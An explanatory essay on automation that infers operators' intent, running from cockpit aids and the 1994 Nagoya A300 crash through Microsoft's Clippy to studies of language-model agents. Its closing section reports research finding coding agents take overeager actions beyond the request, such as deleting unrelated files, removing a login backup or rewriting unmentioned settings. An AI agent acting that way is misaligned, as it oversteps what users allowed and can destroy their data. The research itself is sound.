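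| Explain what happens if the vertical landing beam fails above 1,500 feet | 54% were right |

The take-off answer matters because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot has pulled them back. Some pilots said later that they would have held the levers, but a pilot who doesn't expect them to move may not be ready to do that. When the landing beam failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though its symbols had vanished from the display they were looking directly at.

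Sarter and Woods chose these situations because their earlier studies suggested that pilots found them difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary flying. Some answers were about hypothetical events, such as the abandoned take-off. Still, the study revealed gaps in pilots' knowledge that some of them hadn't known about. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A questionnaire would miss such gaps.

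In most of these cases the pilot obviously wanted to stop on the runway or leave the approach, but lacked the right sequence of switches. An aid that had this goal as an input could have supplied the sequence, which is an argument for giving automation some information about intent. But at Nagoya in 1994, an aid would first have had to infer which of two goals the crew was pursuing.

### One hundred seconds at Nagoya

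On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R carrying 271 people, was making a normal approach to Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the "go lever". This lever selects go-around mode, in which the automation abandons the landing and climbs away. It sits under the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction that a pilot pulls the thrust lever to reduce thrust.

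The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders:

| Seconds after the lever moved | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust begins to rise at about 1,070 feet |
| 7 | The captain tells the first officer to "disengage it" |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go into go-around mode |
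| 25 | The captain points out that the aircraft is in go-around mode |
| About 31 | The stabiliser is close to its nose-up limit |
| 40 | The captain points out the mode again |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection raises the thrust |
| 58 | The captain takes control and pushes the wheel fully forward |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and applies power to climb |
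| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 people. The seven survivors were all seriously injured.

The conflict was possible because two surfaces on the tail control an A300's pitch. Pushing the control wheel moves the elevators, which lowers the nose. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, which is much larger and has a stronger effect for each degree it moves. The first officer pushed the wheel to descend back to the landing path, but the autopilots were set to climb and moved the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up. His push overrode the autopilots' control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser.

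At first the two effects cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, so its path gave the crew little sign of how far the stabiliser had moved. Disconnecting the autopilots didn't help, because the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain that he still couldn't push the nose down. When the captain finally applied full power, the nose pitched up to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

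The captain knew about go-around mode, since he mentioned it twice, but the crew didn't manage to leave it. To do so, they had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, and pressing the button for land mode had no effect. The Commission thinks they probably pressed only that button. Similarly, Sarter and Woods had found that many 737 pilots didn't know how to get out of approach mode.

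The computers that moved the stabiliser worked as their designers had intended. Airbus had let pilots overpower the autopilot so that they could regain control if it malfunctioned, but the manual warned them not to do so when it was working normally. A pilot who doesn't understand why the aircraft is climbing can't easily tell whether the autopilot has malfunctioned. The captain may also have expected to be able to override the autopilot because he had previously flown Boeing 747s.

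Nothing drew the crew's attention to the stabiliser either. During development, the A300-600 had a warning that sounded whenever the stabiliser kept moving. British regulators asked for fewer of these nuisance warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by silencing the sound whenever an autopilot was flying, which removed a warning that the crew at Nagoya needed. A position indicator and two turning wheels remained on the centre pedestal, but they weren't always in the pilots' view and the cockpit was dark.

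Autopilots had moved the stabiliser against pilots' inputs in serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines decided to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. The Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous stabiliser position. It criticised the crew's actions and training, but also the design, the slow response to the earlier incidents and Airbus's failure to explain why the change mattered.

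### Would an intent inferencer have helped?

Plenty of evidence suggested that the crew wanted to land. The controller had cleared them, the landing gear was down, the flaps were set, and the first officer was pushing the nose down while the captain told him to push. The evidence for a go-around was that somebody had triggered the go lever and then engaged the autopilots in go-around mode. Pilots seldom do either by accident, so an aid could reasonably have weighted both actions heavily.

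The Crew Activity Tracking System might well have inferred the wrong intent for the first officer at Nagoya. Callantine and colleagues assumed that a pilot wanted the mode he went on to use, but this first officer had engaged the mode by mistake. The software also tracked only switches and knobs, so it would have missed his long push on the control wheel, which was the best physical evidence of what he wanted.

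An aid that could understand speech would have done better, but perhaps not well enough, because it would have had only a couple of seconds to interpret one ambiguous word. Eleven seconds after the lever moved, the captain said "That" and the first officer acknowledged it. Two seconds later the autopilots were on. The Commission thought the captain might have been asking for the autopilots, repeating his instruction to disengage go-around mode, or not giving an instruction at all. After two years with the recordings, it could not establish which of these was true, or which pilot had engaged the autopilots.

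If the decision aid had still correctly inferred that the crew meant to land, it could have told them how to leave go-around mode and warned them that the stabiliser was nearly at its limit. This would have been more useful than telling them they were in that mode, which the display already showed and the captain had read out.

Taking over would have been much riskier. The aid could have selected land mode and moved the stabiliser back, which might have saved the aircraft if done early. But the captain abandoned the landing 66 seconds after the lever moved. By then the aid would have collected a minute's worth of evidence that the crew intended to land, and it would have had to discard that inference immediately. Otherwise, the crew would have faced a second automatic system working against them, a few hundred feet above the ground. A wrong takeover at that height is so harmful that the threshold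 for acting would have to be very high.

The Airbus modification shows that automation can detect a conflict with its crew without inferring their intent. The computer could disconnect the autopilot when it detected a pilot pushing hard against it, without determining whether he wanted to land or go around. However, the Commission warned that the autopilot could still move the stabiliser against a pilot's inputs below 400 feet.

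### The F-16's last-second pull-up

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from the pilot only when a crash is imminent. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When almost no time remains to recover, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then hands control back. The pilot can override it.

The system hardly needs to infer intent, because almost no pilot wants to fly into the ground. Whether the pilot is diving at a target, flying low to avoid radar, or unconscious, the right response at the last moment is the same. Landing is the main exception, so such a system needs a way to recognise one, such as checking the position of the landing gear.

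Waiting also removes most of the ambiguity. If 1,000 pilots were in steep dives, and 999 intended to pull out while one had lost consciousness, an aid that took control ten seconds before impact would interrupt nearly all of the 999. If it waited until the last moment it could still recover the aircraft, almost all of them would already have pulled out. If just one of them was still diving on purpose, the aid would intervene twice, and one of those interventions would be necessary.

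If saving the aircraft is worth 100 times the harm of an unnecessary pull-up, the aid should act whenever the chance that the pilot needs it is above about 1%. In the example, that chance is only 0.1% at ten seconds, which is too low, but 50% at the last moment, which is easily enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an aid that triggers late has much less need to infer the pilot's intent.

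Unwanted activations can still do harm. A needless pull-up could spoil an attack, expose the aircraft to enemy fire or send it towards another aircraft in the formation. After several, a pilot would have good reason to switch the system off, losing its protection. The override limits the harm from a mistaken activation, and it doesn't defeat the system's purpose, because an unconscious pilot won't use it.

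### Why acting late isn't enough

The A300 also had a protection that acted late and didn't depend on the crew's intentions. When the wing's angle to the airflow became too steep, the aircraft automatically increased thrust to prevent a stall. The assumption that the crew didn't want to stall was as safe as the F-16's assumption about intent, since hardly any pilot wants to stall near the ground. But with the stabiliser almost fully nose-up, the extra thrust pushed the nose higher. The Commission found that this left the crew with less time and fewer ways to recover.

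The F-16 system carries out the whole recovery, whereas the A300's protection only added thrust and relied on the rest of the aircraft being in a suitable state. A late trigger makes it easier to know what the pilot would want, but it leaves less time to correct a wrong action, so the designers need to be surer of what the action will do.

The F-16 and the A300 also differed in what the pilot could notice and undo. An F-16 pilot can hardly miss a sudden roll and pull-up, and regains control when it ends. At Nagoya, the A300's stabiliser moved silently for about 18 seconds and stayed in its new position after the crew disconnected the autopilots. They also had to find out what the autopilots had changed and reverse it.

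## Showing, asking and delegating instead of guessing

At Nagoya the crew could at least read the autopilots' mode on a display. An aid that acts on an inferred goal may give its crew no such indication, and Funk and Miller argue that this would be a problem even if the inference were always right. In their example, a driver following a navigation system's directions decides, after a conversation about milk, to stop at a shop. The system then tells the driver to turn right. If the routes to the shop and to the original destination both begin with a right turn, the instruction is correct either way, and the driver can't tell from it whether the system has inferred the change of plan.

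A pilot who decides to attack a threat instead of flying past it also can't always tell whether the aid has registered the change. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate computed a new cockpit arrangement whenever the set of active tasks changed, but Miller notes that this only occasionally altered what the crew saw. An unchanged screen could therefore mean that the aid had recognised the new plan and had nothing to alter, or that it was still working from the old one.

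Funk and Miller call such an aid a "strong but silent" partner. They cite research on airline crews which found that people who behave this way make poor colleagues, and conclude that a pilot must be able to state an intention and see the aid accept it. They argue that the same applies to machines largely by asking readers whether they would trust a silent agent in combat, even one that had always been right.

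Some pilots might trust an aid with a long record of correct help, and such a record is a good reason for trust. The F-16's collision avoidance system pulls up without consulting the pilot, but it relies on one assumption about intent that almost never fails. If an associate has correctly followed a hundred planned reconnaissance missions, its crew has much less reason to think it will recognize a sudden decision to attack.

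### Does the trade-off follow from the evidence?

Funk and Miller explain the problem as a three-way trade-off between adaptiveness, workload and unpredictability. Adaptiveness is how well the system adjusts to what the situation requires. Suppose two cockpits adapt equally well. In one, the pilot selects every page and map setting, which is a lot of work but produces no surprises. In the other, the automation selects them all, which saves that work but sometimes shows a screen the pilot didn't expect. On Funk and Miller's view, a designer can combine the two approaches but can't eliminate both the workload and the surprises.

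They posited this relationship but didn't measure it. The nearest data come from the helicopter simulation, and they don't fit the trade-off neatly, because average workload fell by 11 points with the associate and pilots still rated it as almost always predictable. These results suggest that designers can remove a good deal of work while causing only a few surprises. They don't refute the trade-off, since Funk and Miller rule out only perfect predictability and the pilots had trained for two weeks. To measure how the number of surprises changes, researchers would need several versions of an aid that adapt equally well but leave different shares of the decisions to the pilot. The helicopter trial had only two versions, and they differed in much more than the pilot's share of decisions.

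Funk and Miller also count a change as unpredictable if the user either didn't expect it or didn't want it. The Pilot's Associate zoomed its map out to 200 nautical miles whenever there were no threats nearby. A pilot could learn to expect that and still dislike it. A display change can also startle a pilot who would have asked for it a moment later. Better inference mainly reduces unwanted changes, while training and consistent behaviour reduce unexpected ones. The trade-off is more convincing for unexpected changes, because an aid that uses evidence the pilot hasn't noticed will sometimes act before he can see why.

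### A panel of four buttons and a penalty for surprises

The four-button intent display in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate let a pilot replace a wrongly inferred task instead of correcting each screen separately. Suppose the aid inferred "actions on contact" while the crew meant to fly on. Without the display, the pilot would have had to restore the navigation symbols, zoom the map back out and perhaps change a page. Because the aid derived all these settings from the same list of tasks, correcting the task could fix them together. The display had room for only one task per crew member, though, so it couldn't reveal a mistake about a second task that was also affecting the screens. The pilots rated the display highly, but the researchers didn't test the associate without it.

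The associate also had a less visible way of limiting surprises. Before a mission, a designer recorded the pilots' preferences, such as where each kind of pop-up window should appear. In flight, the software scored each possible arrangement of the cockpit. An arrangement scored worse if it left out needed information, made the display unstable, put something where the pilot wouldn't expect it or demanded too much work. If there was time, the software looked for one with a better score.

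Funk and Miller compare violating a pilot's expectations to bursting into a meeting with a customer, which is rude unless the building is on fire. The window that asked a crew to accept a new route normally appeared at the lower right of the map, but the software could put it elsewhere if it would cover important targets there. If the penalty is five points for covering the targets and three for moving the window, the software moves the window. If the designers raise the penalty for moving it to six, the window stays where the pilot expects it and covers the targets.

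These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to set. Miller's list of improvements after the simulation began with making the window locations more predictable and accurate, so the original scoring presumably hadn't got the balance right. The penalty can reduce surprises, but it doesn't show the pilot what the aid has inferred.

### Goals that pilots already say aloud

Airline pilots already state many of their goals aloud, because they have to repeat each clearance back to the air traffic controller. *An Agent-Based Cockpit Task Management System* (Funk, 1997) describes the AgendaManager, an aid that made use of this. Ken Funk of Oregon State University developed it; he is not the Harry Funk who wrote with Miller.

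Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 9,000 feet. When the pilot reads the clearance back, the AgendaManager uses speech recognition to record "descend to 9,000 ft" as the pilot's goal. It reads the autopilot's goal directly from the selected modes and target values. If the pilot has set 8,000 feet by mistake, the two goals conflict and an amber message appears. The AgendaManager also checks whether the aircraft is making progress towards each goal and lists the most urgent first, so an engine fire comes above the descent, and the descent above a fuel tank imbalance.

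Funk's team had in mind accidents like the one at Nagoya and another near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. In the Cali accident, a Boeing 757 crew accepted a clearance to one navigation point but accidentally set the flight management system to fly to another. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

The version the team tested recognised only goals for altitude, speed and heading, so it wouldn't have detected that the crew at Nagoya wanted to land. Read-backs also mostly contain goals that came from a controller. A pilot who decides to abandon a landing may be some way into the manoeuvre before telling anyone outside the cockpit.

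Ten airline pilots took part in the evaluation, and the researchers used the first two pilots' sessions to correct problems in the software and procedures. Each pilot flew two 30-minute scenarios in a simplified simulator, one with the AgendaManager and one with a model of a conventional display that warns of engine and system faults. The researchers introduced faults and goal conflicts, and varied which aid each pilot used in which scenario.

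| Measure | AgendaManager | Conventional display | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | 0.057 |
| Time to resolve a goal conflict | 34.7 s | 53.6 s | 0.082 |
| Flying correctly put ahead of system faults, or the reverse | 72% | 46% | 0.031 |
| Time with every function satisfactory | 65% | 52% | 0.025 |
| Average number of unsatisfactory functions | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.047 |
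| Time to correct a system fault | 19.5 s | 19.6 s | 0.98 |
| Time to program the autopilot | 7.0 s | 5.9 s | 0.14 |
| Pilots' rating, from −5 to +5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.0006 |

The pilots took the same time to correct faults with either display. This is reassuring because the procedure was identical, so a difference would have suggested that they were trying harder with the new aid. Goal conflicts were the main reason for collecting pilots' goals, but neither of the two measures of them showed a significant difference at the usual 0.05 level. Funk writes that these results "clearly indicate" success, but with so few pilots they are better described as promising.

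The conventional display monitored the aircraft's systems and wasn't built to detect goal conflicts. The experiment therefore supports telling pilots about such conflicts, but it doesn't show that declared goals work better than inferred ones. It didn't measure workload either.

Woo Chang Cha and Funk had also tried combining declared goals with inferred ones. Their program compared each control movement with a script for the current situation. If no script explained the movement, a sound alerted the pilot to take corrective action. If that failed, the program asked the pilot to state the goal. Ten private and commercial pilots tried it, flying by hand from Eugene to Portland in a simulator. Using results from eight of them, the researchers estimated with 95% confidence that the program recognised at least 87% of spoken goals on the first attempt and at least 99% of inferred ones.

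Inference wasn't really the more accurate method, because the scripts used goals the pilot had already spoken. If he had declared a target speed and then moved the throttle, there was little left to infer. Cha and Funk attributed most of the success to a very simple environment. The team left inference out of the AgendaManager's evaluation and relied on speech.

### Can good manners make up for bad advice?

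An aid can show the right thing and still annoy people by when or how it does so. Miller complained in 2000 that adaptive interfaces often behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do. In 2004, he and Raja Parasuraman tested whether such bad "etiquette" affected performance in a simulated cockpit.

Sixteen people, some of them pilots, flew with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an aid advised them on diagnosing engine faults. The polite version of the aid gave five seconds' warning before its advice, offered no advice if the person was already making the check, and waited for them to finish one check before suggesting another. The rude version interrupted without warning and pressed them to move on too early. The aid's advice was correct for either six or eight faults out of ten.

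Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with the polite version, and trusted it more, at both levels of reliability. They were nearly as accurate with a polite aid that was right 60% of the time as with a rude one that was right 80% of the time. The difference between those two conditions wasn't significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected with 16 participants.

Parasuraman and Miller also tested four more people with an aid that interrupted them with general reminders. The interruptions had no significant effect, which the researchers took as a sign that people mind being told to do what they are already doing, not just being interrupted. Four people are far too few to settle that. If they are right, politeness depends partly on inferring intent, because an aid has to detect what someone is doing before it can avoid telling them to do it. That was easy in the experiment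 because people made their checks through the aid's own screen.

*The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) tried to replicate the result with 208 students at Clemson University. They worked at home on their own computers and had ten seconds each time to find the closest pair of units on a map. The units were taxis and customers for half the students, and friendly and enemy troops for the other half. An automated assistant supplied the distances and was again right 60% or 80% of the time.

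Politeness had no effect on accuracy in the battlefield version. In the taxi version, students with the rude assistant chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for those with the polite one. Etiquette affected answers to only one of the four trust questions Guyton compared, the one about how confident students were that they could do the task without the assistant.

Guyton's study did not closely replicate the 2004 study, in which rudeness meant interrupting people while they worked. Guyton's rude assistant waited until each attempt was over and then blamed the student for mistakes, while the polite one praised or apologised. The results still count against the idea that friendly wording alone improves people's performance.

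The same laboratory, CATLab, described this design in *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024). The paper reports that bad etiquette made people rely more on the automation, which helped when the automation was at its most capable, but also raised their workload and lowered their self-confidence. People who doubt themselves may hand over more of the decision, which helps if the aid is usually right. Gaining acceptance this way would be dangerous for a cockpit aid that sometimes infers the crew's intent incorrectly.

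### Calling a play

Delegation removes the need to infer the main goal, because the operator states it. Playbook, an interface that Miller and his colleagues developed, takes its name from a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. An operator calls a named plan, or "play", such as scouting a road with uncrewed aircraft. The software has a model of the tasks that make up the play and works out the details. The operator can also set some of them, such as which aircraft to send or an area to avoid.

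McCoy and Boys had proposed something similar for the Pilot's Associate, with commands such as "fence check", and ALLY let satellite controllers delegate through menus. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) compares delegation to supervising a human subordinate, because the operator and the automation share a language for describing tasks and the operator chooses when to hand over a task.

A pilot can still call only plays that are already defined in the playbook, so a pilot who improvises has no play to call, just as the plan-goal graph had no plan to match. The software may also misjudge a play's details, or continue the play after the operator has lost interest in it.

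Experiments comparing automation that adjusts itself with automation that the user adjusts could show whether delegation is worth the effort. In 2007, Perceptronics Solutions noted that little research existed on people supervising uncrewed vehicles. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, later tested a more basic assumption, that automation should respond to how well the operator is coping. They divided people who were supervising several aircraft into two groups. The level of automation changed according to performance in one group and as time passed in the other.

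The groups performed about equally well, so an earlier benefit from adaptive automation may have come from the change itself, which could have refreshed people's attention. But the automation level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reason for the changes. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up that pairs people across the two groups and changes the level at the same moments for both. Neither group could choose the level, so the experiment didn't directly test delegation.

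Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 active-duty military aviators in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Each aviator completed four trials of a computer task that imitates the demands of flying. Automation was available for four subtasks and was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators could switch it on themselves, which the researchers called delegation, or when prompted, which they called compliance.

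Delegation and compliance with prompts were both linked to more use of the automation, but the link was stronger for delegation, with a coefficient of 0.309 against 0.193 for compliance. An aviator who chooses to hand over a task probably already wants help with it, so this doesn't prove that choosing made them keep the automation on. Testing that would require assigning some aviators to delegation and others to prompts.

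The aviators' answers to trust questionnaires didn't predict how much they used the automation. So the high ratings that other pilots gave the intent display and the AgendaManager may not mean that pilots would use these aids much.

### What it costs to tell the machine

Designers wanted aids to infer intent because a pilot under attack has no time to explain it. Intent displays, spoken goals and plays all bring back some of that work, and are likely to require it when something goes wrong, because that is when a crew's goals change fastest. Pilots may also forget to update the aid. In an earlier simulator study, Funk's group had found that people managed their tasks less well as their workload rose.

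Cha and Funk measured this cost most directly, by asking their pilots to rate their workload on the same flight with and without the goal program:

| Part of the flight | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off and climb | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Cruise and descent | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Descent and approach | 4.8 | 4.4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and they wrote that it "may be safely concluded" that the program added no workload. Their data don't support that. Workload was higher with the program in all three parts of the flight, and the difference for take-off and climb only just missed significance. Their figures for that part are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about two points, or two thirds of the workload without the program. A test with eight pilots, none of them under fire, can't rule out a substantial increase in workload.

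We learn less from the other experiments. The workload scores from the helicopter simulation include any effort the pilots spent correcting the associate, but the researchers didn't measure that effort separately. The AgendaManager's evaluation measured how long pilots took to resolve a conflict, but not how much work it took them to declare their goals.

Ranes and colleagues provide some support for the designers' original worry. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher, which suggests that a busy crew may want the aid to raise the subject. They were also more likely to delegate in subtasks that changed continuously, such as tracking a target and managing resources. Using the automation more improved their scores but didn't lower the workload they reported, and an operator who hands over a task still has to monitor it.

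Whether inference saves time over having the pilot declare each goal depends on how often the inference is wrong and how long a mistake takes to fix. Suppose a pilot changes goals ten times in a mission and needs three seconds to declare each one, or 30 seconds in all. An aid that infers the goals correctly 80% of the time makes two mistakes. If each takes ten seconds to notice and correct, inference takes only 20 seconds. But if the pilot also spends a second checking the intent display after each change, the total rises to 30 seconds and the aid saves no time. With those checks included, the aid would save ten seconds at 90% accuracy and add ten at 70%.

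## AI assistants that act on inferred goals

Before he tried to infer the goals of people using spreadsheets, Eric Horvitz helped build the 1988 prototype in which Cooper and colleagues estimated the probabilities of a pilot's competing goals. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz describes that research as an ancestor of Lumière, which he and his colleagues started at Microsoft in 1993. Lumière led to the Office Assistant, best known as the animated paperclip "Clippy".

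The researchers behind the paperclip had a direct connection to the cockpit work. Renwick Curry, who co-wrote the 1988 report, also co-wrote the paper on the Pilot's Associate interface. The report came partly from Search Technology, the company that built knowledge bases for that interface. Miller and Dorneich wrote that the paperclip's developers had little or no contact with the cockpit work, which may be true of the product team.

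### From the cockpit to the paperclip

The Lumière team wanted software to infer users' goals, and first tested whether people could do so. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese et al., 2013), an account of this 1990s work, describes how participants did spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The participants believed that the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts, who didn't know what the tasks were, could identify participants' goals by watching, but they found it difficult and were usually unsure.

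Bad advice did a lot of harm. Participants tried out the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with their task. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the goal correctly, and gave more of the same advice. Software that treated a user's cooperation as confirmation could make the same mistake. The experts gradually became more cautious, breaking their advice into small steps and using phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

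The team's prototype for Excel estimated which of about 40 problems the user was having and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment. If someone searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and then paused, both estimates could rise. Older actions counted for less, and the experts specified a half-life for some actions, measured by how many actions had followed.

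When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion and a slider for adjusting the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and disappeared, and the prototype didn't offer help again until its estimate of the most likely problems changed.

Microsoft kept only part of this when it released the Office Assistant in 1997:

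| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goals it could infer | About 40 problems | Up to thousands in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of actions over time | A few recent, simple actions |
| Record of the user's skills | Yes | No |
| Questions typed by the user | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| When it showed inferred help | On request, or when the probability passed the user's threshold | Only on request |

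The part that Microsoft kept could still be useful. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* gives the example of a user who clicks Print, cancels and clicks Print again. If the user then clicked on the assistant, it would suggest help with printing.

The interruptions that people remember came from a separate set of rules. Horvitz writes that the Office team used these fairly simple rules to bring the character forward with tips, and that the researchers worried this would distract people. According to Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), the optional periodic tips were essentially random.

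The most notorious rule, in Word, offered help with writing a letter when a user started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, calls this "really the mistake" in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. The assistant had almost certainly inferred the goal correctly, but few people needed the help it offered, because accepting it opened a complicated set of options that mostly went unused.

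According to Sinofsky, one of the Microsoft researchers complained that the assistant failed because the product used too little of their technology. Sinofsky disagrees and thinks the probabilistic approach was itself inadequate for software with so many commands. Microsoft never released the full Lumière design alongside the rules, so the product's failure doesn't show who is right.

The character was also unpopular for reasons unrelated to inference. Early users quoted by Salon called it "cutesy" and "obnoxious". Swartz found in *Why People Hate the Paperclip* that an assistant's appearance, its manners and the labels people gave it affected how people responded to it. Microsoft turned the assistant off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016). The character's failure is therefore weak evidence that people reject an aid because it misreads their intentions.

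### Goals in words, with the limits left out

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Someone who asks one to "clean up the project folder" has stated a goal, and the agent can act on it even if no engineer has put folder-cleaning in a list of plans. But it has to infer what the request leaves out, including which files are clutter, whether it may delete them, and whether it may change anything outside the folder.

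Cockpit associates also had to infer what their users would permit, but pilots settled many permissions before a mission. Pilots had also trained in shared procedures, so an associate could often assume that a crew on a reconnaissance mission would proceed in a standard way. Two office workers who ask an AI assistant for a "clean" folder may want quite different things, and they have no shared procedure that defines the term.

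An associate can also keep monitoring the pilot's actions. A language-model agent may receive a one-sentence instruction and then take hundreds of actions while the user does something else. If it misinterprets the instruction, the user may do nothing that would reveal the mistake.

The agent usually has more time to ask than an aid in a fighter under attack, though its user may not be there to answer. The agent's possible actions are also much harder to list. GT-CATS tracked 15 types of switch press and knob setting, while a coding agent can write almost any command. The accuracy figures for cockpit systems are therefore very weak evidence of how well an agent will understand its user.

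### Do agents ask when something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software problems. A language model shortened each problem's description, removing details such as error messages. Another language model, which had the full description, played the user and answered the agent's questions.

In one experiment, the agent received either the full or the shortened description and could choose whether to ask. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. These are some of the results:

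| Model and prompt | Asked when the description was complete | Didn't ask when details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it could ask | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking was critical | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told it could ask | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told to check for missing information | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to check for missing information | 95% | 9% |
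| Qwen 3 Coder, with any of the prompts | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 rarely failed to ask when details were missing, but only because it asked almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that improved on both measures when the prompt encouraged it most strongly.

Half the descriptions were incomplete, which is probably more than in much ordinary work. If only 100 of 1,000 requests lacked something essential, then at the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the prompt to check would ask about 91 of those and about 216 of the 900 complete ones. Only 30% of the requests it asked about would be incomplete. For Claude Sonnet 4 with the strongest prompt, about 75% would be.

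Asking questions helped the agents when the researchers required it, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions. It tended to explore the code first, then ask only about what it couldn't find. But the simulated user was more cooperative than many real ones, and the shortened descriptions were vaguer than typical incomplete reports. Some models may also have seen the solutions during training, which would help them succeed without asking.

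In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks, including office work, coding and jobs that combined several online tools. They removed one or two pieces of information from each instruction, then ran agents on the result to see whether the missing information mattered. A short instruction isn't necessarily incomplete, since an agent that can find the right file by looking in a folder doesn't need to ask for the file's name.

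The researchers produced 285 incomplete instructions in this way. On the 100 that involved online tools, the agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts this often:

| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, unable to ask | Incomplete, able to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
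| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Pu and colleagues only included tasks that both models could complete with full instructions, so the two scores of 100% don't mean that those models were perfect. A user normally wants the first attempt to succeed, so the other scores are probably higher than a user would experience.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of all attempts, so its questions are weak evidence that it had recognised a gap. Agents had reliably completed a fifth of these tasks without the missing information. At that rate, GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least four fifths of the attempts at those tasks.

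On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 11% of attempts, and being able to ask didn't raise its success rate above 79%. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. How often a model asks in one kind of work is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will ask in another.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording could cause more trouble than missing details. Agents often chose a file and continued confidently when an instruction referred to "the file", but they were sometimes more likely to notice the gap and ask when it didn't mention a file.

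Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their error rates may not hold for the best agents in October 2026, but the methods still apply.

### Help that nobody requested

An assistant that offers help unprompted has to infer both what users are doing and whether they want to be interrupted. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) evaluates a programming assistant that stepped in when, for example, a user ran the program or finished a block of code. Users engaged with 212 of its 398 interventions, or 53.3%. They ignored or missed 34.7%, and the other 12.1% disrupted their work.

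Timing made a large difference. Users engaged with 73.1% of interventions after multi-line changes and 66.7% after they ran the program, but they ignored about half of those that came after each completed block of code. Many of these only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the user needed anything else, much like the Office paperclip's offers to help with letters.

The assistant sometimes misread what users intended. It treated code comments and selected text as clues, but some users wrote comments to request help while others wrote them for themselves. Engagement doesn't measure these mistakes directly because, as the Lumière experiment showed, people may explore a suggestion that has nothing to do with their goal.

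*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as they used an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. Across 229 interventions, the developers accepted suggestions more readily after committing a change (saving it to the project's history) than in the middle of a task. This suggests an assistant can avoid many unwelcome interruptions by waiting for a natural break, without inferring anything more about the developer's goal.

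The developers also interpreted well-timed suggestions faster than answers they had requested, taking 45.4 seconds compared with 101.4. This doesn't necessarily mean unrequested help is better, because people may ask for help mainly with harder problems, whose answers take longer to understand.

### Doing more than the user allowed

An agent can understand a task correctly and still do things the user never agreed to. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless requests. They counted an action as "overeager" if it went beyond the request, such as deleting unrelated files, removing an old backup of login details or rewriting settings the user hadn't mentioned.

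The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pairs of tasks that differed in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. Its rate of overeager actions was 0% when the prompt included this statement and 17.1% when it didn't. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every underlying model they compared across agents.

The figures for Claude Code are consistent with 13 overeager runs in 76 pairs. If that was the sample, the true rate without the statement could plausibly be from about 10% to 27%. The difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

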